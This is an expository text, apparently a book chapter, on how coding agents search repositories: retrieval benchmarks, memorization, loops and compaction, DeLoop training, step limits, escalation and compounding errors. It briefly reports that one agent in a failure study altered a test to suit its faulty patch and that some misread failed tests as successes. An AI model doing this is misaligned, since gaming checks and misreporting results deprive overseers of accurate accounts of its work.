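A search can also start from something other than an issue statement. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, July 2026) has 345 software development tasks from 25 repositories. An agent may have to find the tests for a proposed change, the files that explain a reviewer's comment, the cause of a failed test, or other files that an edit affects. Each task lists the files the agent needs to read next.

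On 287 of these tasks, GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the listed files in 35.2% of runs. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.4 missed them all in 27.2% and GPT-5.5 in 29.3%. When the agents did find a listed file, it was usually at the second or third step. In 16.7% of the 287 tasks, a semantic index had at least one listed file among its first 20 results while GPT-5.4 found none. In another 10.1%, GPT-5.4 found one and the index did not. The comparison somewhat favors the index, because GPT-5.4 opened or named only about six files per task. The lists come from real code changes, so an agent may also have read a useful file that is not listed.

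In a small experiment with 45 tasks, Qin and Xie gave GPT-5.5 different files at the start and let it search from there:

| Files supplied at the start | Tasks in which the agent saw a needed file | Tool calls | F1 of its final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Random irrelevant files | 73% | 8.5 | 0.34 |
| Best keyword matches | 80% | 6.2 | 0.40 |
| Best matches from an index and a code map | 80% | 5.4 | 0.40 |
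| All the needed files | 100% | 4.2 | 0.63 |

Even irrelevant files helped the agent find a needed file in ten more tasks. They also made it search more than twice as long, so it had probably stopped too early without them. Relevant files brought better results with fewer calls. When the agent had all the needed files from the start, its final list still reached an F1 of only 0.63, because it dropped some of them or added files that were not needed. Each condition was run only once per task, so the small differences between the search methods mean little.

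Sometimes the repository contains no answer. If the bank in the bookkeeping example had started exporting damaged statements, no file in the importer would explain the fault, and the agent should return nothing. The benchmark includes 50 real issues that maintainers traced to another program, an outside service or a user's mistake. In another 32 cases, the researchers paired an issue with the wrong repository.

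The researchers tested search methods rather than agents on these cases. Each method returned nothing if its best match scored below a threshold. A keyword method correctly returned nothing for all 32 wrong repositories, but for only 34% of the real issues without an answer. When the researchers set the thresholds using only real issues, a semantic method correctly returned nothing in 94% of the cases without an answer. But it also returned nothing for 62% of the queries that did have one, and its overall success rate fell from 48.9% to 33.4%. A low similarity score is therefore an unreliable sign that the repository has no answer. An agent could do better by reading the code and ruling out possible causes, but Härtel's agents almost never answered "unclear", even when people had.

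### Memorized repositories

Most of these tests use public code that models may have seen in training. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the benchmark as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar repositories. A model that remembers where Django handles a certain feature can open the right file at once. It will score high on recall without showing that it could find the file in unfamiliar code.

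In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues measured how much models had memorized of SWE-bench Verified. They showed the models each issue piece by piece, without access to the code, and checked the answers for details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of memorization on more than 65% of the issues and reproduced parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

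They then disguised the repositories. A program renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and restored the original names in the agent's commands before running them. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did.

| | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in actions |
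|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Gemini worked only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorization. Changing only the names lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points in the three models tested this way, while rewording the issues had little or no effect. In the two models whose actions the researchers categorized, more than 80% of the additional actions were exploration. In the original version of one Django issue, the agent searched for a familiar method name and found the faulty code almost immediately. In the disguised version, it had to explore the folders, tests and configuration files first. It submitted the same patch both times, but took 37 actions in the original version and 217 in the disguised one.

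The new names might simply make the code harder to understand. A model can't tell from the name `LedgerSuite` that the class handles database queries, whether or not it remembers Django. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise, and needed only 8% more actions with it. This supports the explanation that memory accounts for the difference, but a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five issues, which such a small test could easily miss.

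Memorization may also explain part of the results from altered repositories, because Li and colleagues renamed the files that needed fixing, which removed familiar paths as well as adding steps to the search. In the tests for *ContextBench*, Devstral 2 sometimes wrote a complete solution before seeing any code, including the results it expected from its commands. One such response contained 107 commands. The researchers suspect that the model had seen the tasks in training, although it may also have been unfamiliar with the harness.

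An agent working in a company's private repository can't rely on memory, because the code is as new to the model as a disguised repository's. But the company's developers usually chose names that describe what the code does, which gives the agent better clues than a name like `LedgerSuite`. Its results will therefore probably fall short of the published scores by less than the disguised repositories suggest.

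## Why agents repeat themselves and fail to stop

An agent that hasn't found the evidence it needs can keep looking, and some agents repeat the same search many times. If the agent never decides to stop, the run ends only when it reaches a limit. This is the opposite fault to answering before opening issue 398. In tests by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, most of the runs that cycled or stalled came from the delegating agent.

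### What counts as a loop

Suppose the agent in the bookkeeping example searches for "too many columns", reads `importer/reader.py`, and then runs the same search again. The files have not changed, so it gets the same three matches and has spent a step without learning anything. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop as a repeat of this kind. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t and oₜ the observation, and let κ remove differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. Each step then has a signature xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), and

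sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, and 0 otherwise.

A run loops if sₜ = 1 at least once. The two observations must match exactly, so an agent that edits the code, reruns a test and gets a new result has not looped. In one setting that Chen and colleagues studied, about 30% of repeated calls returned something new. Their definition can still count a useful repeat as a loop, because an agent learns that an edit did not work when the test fails again with exactly the same message. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for faults in how coding agents work, therefore exempts reruns that check a change, as well as commands whose output varies with time.

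OpenHands uses a stricter definition, which counts an agent as stuck only after it makes the same call and gets the same result four times in a row. That rule would miss the repeated search above, because the agent read a file in between. It would also miss an agent that alternates between two calls.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) applies several definitions to the same runs and shows how much the choice of definition matters. SWE-agent worked on 90 bugs with three models while a monitor checked for unproductive patterns and sent the agent advice.

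| Pattern | Runs in which it occurred, out of 1,080 |
|---|---|
| The same call three times in a row | 34 (3.1%) |
| The same sequence of action types three times in a row | 42 (3.9%) |
| Three successive stretches of similar steps | 570 (52.8%) |

The broadest definition can catch an agent that keeps rewording its search, such as from "wide" to "width" to "broad", without getting closer to the cause. But it also catches ordinary work. A language model reviewed the 1,841 alerts of this type and rejected 700. Chen and colleagues likewise found that near-duplicate calls were common. When the agent had its full history, these calls were more frequent in tasks it solved than in tasks it failed.

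*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) used a broader definition, counting every run in which an agent called the same tool twice with identical arguments, whatever the tool returned. Gemini 3 Flash did this in 30% to 45% of runs on two sets of questions when it planned one step at a time, but in 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned the whole sequence in advance. It often repeated a call after an error or an empty result. When the search tool returned only its best match, the share of runs with a repeat rose to 66.9%. The definition accounts for only part of the difference between these figures and the 3.1% for SWE-agent, because the models and tasks also differed.

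### What compaction removes

Compaction lets a run continue when it outgrows the context window. In Chen and colleagues' main setup, compaction ran whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens. The harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the agent's own model summarized everything in between.

A summary can keep a finding but drop the steps that led to it. For example, if it includes only the fact that an importer rejects wide files, the agent may search for the error message again to locate the check.

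Chen and colleagues measured the effect on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. One task was to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent had to search for an unvisited server and then mark it as visited. In one run it made the same search three times without marking the server, and got the same coordinates each time.

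| Runs with a loop | Full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows include only tasks long enough to trigger compaction. Loops became more common in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-8B, the loop rate was 51.0% when compaction began at 8,192 tokens and 64.7% when it began at 2,048. Coding agents usually have far larger context windows, and the Gemini models had to summarize at only 1,400 tokens, so these rates do not predict how often a commercial coding agent loops.

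In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the missing record causes the repeats. They took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs where the agent was about to act after compaction. At each point, they sampled the next action eight times from a history that included the agent's latest completed call and its result, and eight times from the same history without them. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

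An agent can loop even when its earlier calls are still in its context, as Qwen3-8B did in 29.0% of runs with its full history. When summaries replaced part of the history, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that the context still contained in full, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the summary had replaced. The additional loops therefore came from the summarized part of the run, while the agent repeated calls it could still see about as often as before.

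Compaction can also lead to failed actions and repeated work. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) restored an agent to the same point in a simulated set of apps and let it continue with either the original messages or a summary. On its first step, the agent made about one more blocked or failed action per nine continuations with the summary than with the original messages. It also repeated exploration it had already done. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, three times under each condition. Summarizing more often made their success less consistent but had a smaller effect on whether they could solve a task at all. The agents often took extra steps to reconstruct what the summary had left out.

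### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues then used the loops as training data. When an agent loops and later does something else, the run contains both a bad action and a better one. Their method, DeLoop, uses the looping call as the rejected action y⁻. The preferred action y⁺ is the first later call that differs from y⁻ and is not a loop. Both actions share the context x that the agent had just before it looped. In the server example, y⁻ is the repeated search and y⁺ is the call that marks the server as visited. A program can find these pairs by comparing calls and observations, without knowing whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

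The training method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. The loss falls as the model comes to favor y⁺ over y⁻ more than the original did. Both halves of the pair matter. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs.

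The table shows each model with summaries, before and after training on pairs from its own runs:

| | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

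Shorter runs, which offer fewer chances to loop, do not fully explain the drop in looping. Even at steps five to nine of a run, the share of Qwen3-8B's actions that looped fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

Training taught the model, in large part, to stop. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the trained Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%. It chose the recorded better action about as often as before, in roughly a fifth of cases, but it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. Answering early often did not reduce accuracy. On 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1%, the same share as the original model, which took 13 steps.

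A low loop rate can be misleading. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. Chen and colleagues prove a simple bound that explains why. Suppose an agent can't tell new actions from repeats, and each action it takes after compaction has a probability of at least δ of being a loop. If the agent makes at most ε looping actions per task on average, it can take at most ε/δ actions after compaction. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, that is two actions. Such an agent can avoid loops only by taking fewer actions, so an evaluation should report the success rate and number of steps along with the loop rate.

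### Loops as a cause and a sign of failure

Chen and colleagues compared six models, and in all of them, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one (59.5% against 33.4% on average). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. A loop wastes steps the agent could have used to make progress. But a difficult task can also cause both the loop and the failure, because an agent that can't find a useful next step is more likely to repeat itself.

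The training results help separate these explanations. Qwen3-8B failed in 84.9% of runs with a loop and 67.7% of runs without one. If loops caused the whole 17.2-point difference, eliminating them from 51.2% of runs should have raised success by about 0.512 × 17.2 = 8.8 points, but it rose by 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2. This close match may be partly luck, since the failure rates and the gains come from different sets of tasks and the training changed more than the loops. Still, the contrast suggests that the larger model could use the steps it saved, while the smaller one mostly lacked the ability to solve the tasks it had been looping on.

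Qwen3-32B fits the same explanation. Compaction had lowered its success rate by 9.0 points, and training recovered 7.1 of those points. Loops were therefore probably a cause of failure for the larger models and mainly a sign of failure for Qwen3-8B.

Success and looping can also change independently. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from environments other than CodeGym, it still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs but solved 31.3% of the tasks, more than after training on CodeGym pairs. In AppWorld, a version trained on pairs from several environments looped in 40.9% of runs instead of 73.7%, but its success rate fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

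### Limits, and programs that lack them

A developer who can't retrain the model can still rely on a step limit, which also stops an agent that circles through varied searches. But the limit has to cover the part of the program that repeats. In this invented example it does not:

```python
valid = False
while not valid:
    report = run_agent(task, max_steps=20)
    valid = check(report)
```

Each run of the agent stops after 20 steps, but nothing limits how many runs the program starts. If the report fails the check for the same reason every time, the program keeps starting new runs until someone stops it.

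Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 public agent projects for such faults with IAL-Scan, a tool that analyzes a program's code without running it. IAL-Scan finds cycles that can keep triggering model or tool calls, or keep adding to the context, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. It reported 74 faults, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

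The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was an unlimited retry after an error or a rejected result. In another 16 cases, the program kept calling tools for as long as the model requested them, and in 14 it let several agents talk to each other with no limit on turns. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returned an empty response, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt also made the context longer.

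Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but IAL-Scan covers only Python programs built with eight common frameworks, and the researchers found seven cases it had missed. The analysis shows that a program could run forever, not that it has. It also doesn't measure how often agents loop within a limit, as they did in CodeGym, where every run ended after at most 30 model turns. An unlimited cycle is also a security risk. Hou and colleagues point out that an outsider could run up the owner's bill by writing an issue report that keeps triggering errors.

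### Blocking, warning and keeping records

A harness can also respond to a loop before the agent reaches the limit. Chen and colleagues tested several such remedies on Qwen3-8B with summaries, without retraining it:

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Remind the agent that it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
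| Have the agent criticize its own work when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Refuse exact repeats | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| List the actions already tried in the summary | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Retrieve earlier steps from a memory | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |

Ending stuck runs lowered the success rate, so some of those agents would have recovered. Blocking repeated calls stopped nearly all of them from running, but agents still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. The model still had to generate each of those calls, so the block saved almost nothing. It could also harm a coding agent's work, because this version of the block returned the earlier result instead of a new one. An agent that reran a test after an edit would get the old outcome.

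Giving the agent a structured list of its past actions did not reduce looping either, although removing the record of a single action had made repeats far more common. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 64.4% of runs with the list and in 47.1% with an ordinary summary. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to use the records they have, so they trained the model instead of redesigning the summary.

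Warnings worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing DNA sequencing data. The agent's model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. When the harness detected this, it forced the agent to write a summary, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. A limit on calls stopped the other two. The agent had apparently finished its work in these cases and only needed prompting to report it, whereas a reminder gives no new ideas to an agent that doesn't know how to continue.

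In the SWE-agent tests, Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of advice, from a short reminder to specific suggestions by a second model. Advice often changed what the agent did next, and the short reminder worked best overall. But agents that had made the same call three times in a row were hard to correct. They stopped promptly after 80 of 164 alerts, and after 60 of those 80 they repeated another call later in the run. The number of bugs fixed hardly changed, from 101 of 270 without advice to between 99 and 105 with each of the four kinds.

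A warning can also interrupt an agent that is about to recover. In a pilot study with 30 Python bugs, one model running without warnings made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it moved on by itself. In the main study, the researchers therefore waited for a third identical call before warning the agent. In another pilot run, a test failed because the testing library was missing. The agent without warnings installed the library, while the agent with warnings first tried to write alternative code. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) tries to avoid such interruptions with a second check. When a simple rule flags a possible loop, a model reads a digest of the last 24 actions and decides whether the agent is stuck. The model is instructed to leave the agent alone if there is any sign of progress.

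### Showing the agent its own context

Agents usually don't choose what compaction keeps. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, argue that models could make this choice if they had the necessary information. When four models estimated the size of their own context, they were typically off by 43% to 84%.

VISTA divides the context into numbered blocks and shows the agent a table with each block's size, age and status, as well as the remaining space. The agent can archive a block, which moves its exact text to a file and leaves a short summary and the file's location in the context. If the agent needs the text later, it reads the file. When the context exceeds its limit, the harness disables the other tools until the agent has freed enough space.

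Keeping the exact text matters because an agent can't know in advance which detail it will need. Suppose a run has produced N pieces of evidence of k bits each, and the context has room for only B bits. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent without access to the originals can reproduce a randomly chosen piece with a probability of at most

B / (Nk) + 1/k.

An agent with room for 10,000 bits can keep only about 10% of a set of 100 pieces of 1,000 bits each. An agent that can reopen the archived file can always reproduce any piece that fits in its context.

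Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks involving material such as emails and spreadsheets. Gemini 3 Flash solved 22.7% of them with an ordinary harness, 50.7% with VISTA, and 37.3% with VISTA's archive but not its table. Without the table, the agent archived blocks 255 times and reopened them only 57 times. With it, the agent archived 69 times and reopened 105 times, apparently because it needed the sizes to choose the right blocks. The published results cover success and cost but not loop rates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer repeated calls. An exact archive should at least reduce the need to repeat old searches.

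### Escalation to a stronger model

A harness can also use a loop as the signal to bring in a more capable model. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with Jev, a fast and cheap model that chooses from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. The harness counts how often Jev has taken each action in the same observed situation. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in that situation, a stronger model takes over for at most two actions and then returns control to Jev.

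The tests used three kinds of text game: household tasks in ALFWorld, finding and fetching an object in MapReader, and cooking. The last two rows are averages over seven stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

| Tasks solved | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, forced to choose a different action | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
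| Jev with escalation | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Stronger model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Escalation cost 31% to 71% less than using the stronger model throughout. Unlike blocking Qwen3-8B's repeats, forcing Jev to choose a different action also helped, but much less than escalation did. In MapReader, forcing a different action cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, compared with 282 under escalation, but still left 38% of the tasks unsolved. Most of escalation's benefit therefore came from the stronger model's ability to work out what to do next, rather than from reducing repeats.

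The timing of the switch also mattered. The harness solved 99% of MapReader tasks when a loop triggered the switch to the stronger model, but only 74% when it switched at random moments and used the stronger model for about the same number of actions. In a smaller test on 60 tasks, switching one repeat earlier solved no more tasks, and switching one repeat later solved fewer. Both changes increased the number of requests to the stronger model.

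Yu and colleagues did not test code search, but a harness could detect a repeated search in a repository just as easily. The cooking games show the weakness of escalation. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 alone but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. In each of the 17 failures, Jev had taken an irreversible action, such as ruining an ingredient, without first entering a loop that the harness could detect. Searching a repository changes nothing, so a late escalation there wastes only steps. An agent that can also delete files or publish changes may do lasting damage without repeating itself.

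## How errors compound over a long search

A simple formula shows why early mistakes could make long searches unreliable, though real searches differ from it in several ways.

### The simple formula

Suppose a search has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with the same probability p regardless of what happened before. The whole search then succeeds with probability

pⁿ

With p = 0.98 and n = 50, this gives 36%, although the agent makes only one mistake in 50 steps on average. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the probability becomes

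(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that repairs three quarters of its mistakes completes the same search 78% of the time.

| Probability of success, p = 0.98 | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| Three quarters of errors repaired | 95% | 78% | 37% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s:

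H = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.98 has about a 50% chance of completing a 34-step task. With the same chance of success, it could complete a 69-step task at 0.99 per step and a 693-step task at 0.999. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete, so an improvement that looks small on short tests can make much longer tasks possible.

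### What the formula leaves out

Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that p never changes and that agents never correct themselves. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

The formula also treats every step as essential. In the bookkeeping example, searching for the wrong word may waste only one step, while misreading issue 398 ruins the answer. If errors at only 10 of the 50 steps could ruin the answer, the agent would succeed 82% of the time.

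Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.961 on the other half. The average is still 0.98, but the agent completes 54% of 50-step tasks, compared with 36% if the probability were 0.98 on every task. It completes 95% of the easy tasks and 14% of the hard ones. Errors can also cluster within a run. For example, SWE-agent was much less likely to complete an edit after one failed attempt.

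A tool result can expose a mistake. If the agent misspells a file name, the harness returns an error and the agent can try again. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of developers, distinguishes such format errors from output that is valid but wrong for the task. Errors of the second type can spread unnoticed, and catching them often requires an explicit check. They are a particular risk in a search because a badly chosen query can still return real text from real files.

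You can't work out p, the chance that an agent gets a step right, from its success rate on whole tasks. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) studied 120 runs of three coding agents, averaging about 24 steps each. The agents' average success rate was about 27%, and solving p²⁴ = 0.27 gives p ≈ 0.95. But an agent would have the same success rate if it made no errors on 27% of its tasks and had no chance on the rest.

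### One wrong guess in a search

Suppose the agent in the bookkeeping example reads issue 412 and guesses that the user's bank has changed its file format. The guess is reasonable, since the file has one more column than the program accepts.

1. The agent searches for "statement format" instead of the error message, and opens a file that describes the layouts of different banks.
2. A comment there says that some banks have added a balance column. The agent takes this to mean that the user's bank has done so, although the comment names no banks.
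3. It searches the issues for "balance column" and finds two users whose banks did add one. This seems to confirm the guess, but the query was likely to find only such cases.
4. It returns to issue 412, where a user says that version 2.3 accepted the same file. A change in the bank's format can't explain this. The agent assumes, without checking, that version 2.3 ignored extra columns.
5. It answers that the bank has added a column and that the user should delete it before importing the file.

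Every tool call worked as intended, so the harness reported no error. The guess determined the queries, and later steps relied on the misread comment as fact. The comment also stayed in the context, where it made the contradictory evidence easier to dismiss. *TRAIL* (2025), a study of errors in agent runs, warns that a misinterpreted tool result can spread through an agent's reasoning. A subagent's incomplete report can mislead the main agent in the same way.

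The agent could still have recovered at step 4 by checking the history of the column limit, which would have shown the drop from 20 to 12. But by then it was investigating the file format and had little reason to look there.

### Failed runs and their first error

Wrong turns like this also occur in real repositories. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three systems had failed to resolve. The systems were two agents, OpenHands and a simpler one from Anthropic, and the fixed pipeline Agentless, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people independently labeled each case and, for the agents, marked the step where the decisive failure appeared.

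In several cases, the system followed the first clue to the wrong code. One bug report about pylint, a tool that checks Python code, mentioned the option "verbose". The system searched for that word and edited one of the many files it found, but the fault was in three others. In SymPy, the system changed the file where a crash report ended, but the fault was in another file, which had passed an empty list to the first.

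Of the issues that Agentless failed to resolve, 51.3% involved an error in locating the fault. About half of the two agents' failures involved errors in the later cycle of testing and revising. Agents should catch their mistakes at this stage, but some misread a failed test as a success. One agent changed a test to suit its faulty patch, and another lost track of the original bug after an unrelated setup error.

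Other researchers look for the earliest error. *Aegis* (2025) classified 142 failed runs by their first unsuccessful subtask, because an early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong data, can make all the later steps wrong. It did not count mistakes that the agent corrected before they affected the result. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also describes how one failed step can cause later ones to fail. *ProbeAgent* (2026) mentions AgentDebug, a method that analyzes failed runs to locate errors or guide corrective feedback.

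Failed runs alone can't show how often an early error leads to failure. In the example with p = 0.98 and three quarters of errors repaired, 64% of 50-step runs contain at least one error, but only 22% fail, so about two thirds of the runs with an error succeed. A researcher who read only the failed runs would find an error in every one and might wrongly conclude that errors usually cause failure.

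How well agents recover from errors seems to depend partly on their training. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 runs in which three models worked with files and databases without extended reasoning. In some runs, the model guessed the structure of a database instead of inspecting it, or replaced a missing item with a similar one. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable. Roig attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning, because the original DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture but scored lower.

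A second agent may also catch errors that the first one misses. Liu and colleagues added a supervising agent that reviewed the work and could redirect it. This system resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve, though OpenHands might have resolved some of them on a second attempt.

### Models that see their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary that mapped common words to numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

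Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors alone don't explain the decline.

Accuracy could have declined because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect, while smaller ones became less accurate. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further in both large and small models. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest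 that models trained to continue a text also tend to continue its pattern of mistakes.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text, or because the harness removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

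Reasoning also let models do more in a single response. Even large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it, but GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Putting all the context in a single call avoids a chain of tool calls, but the model may still need a long chain of reasoning to use that context.

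Adding numbers is much simpler than investigating a bug, where an agent has to decide what to look up and can return to earlier evidence. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including household tasks and online shopping. No one seems to have repeated the altered-history test on the frontier models of late 2026.

In a related experiment, Zhao found that reasoning does not keep the error rate constant (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, November 2026). Two open reasoning models worked through chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. Each chain had a short version and one twice as long, so Zhao could compare the models on the same early steps.

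In the first test, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the effect for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the extra numbers added only 144 tokens, far less than a typical search result.

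When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the next 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short chain. This suggests that dividing a long task can help if something verifies the intermediate result. A search agent could similarly start its next stage from a checked finding, but any error in that finding would carry over. Both models are small, and neither used tools in these tests.

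### Ord's half-life and METR's time horizons

The research organization METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of its tasks, which are mainly software-related, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length, called the agent's 50% time horizon, measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

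Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task requires. The success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

where t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the compounding formula with minutes of human work as steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The length it completes 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

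METR's measurements show a larger drop between the 50% and 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts from their 50% horizons.

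In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate in favor of a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if it is smaller. Another researcher had estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Taken literally, this means that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, which is the opposite of what compounding errors would produce.

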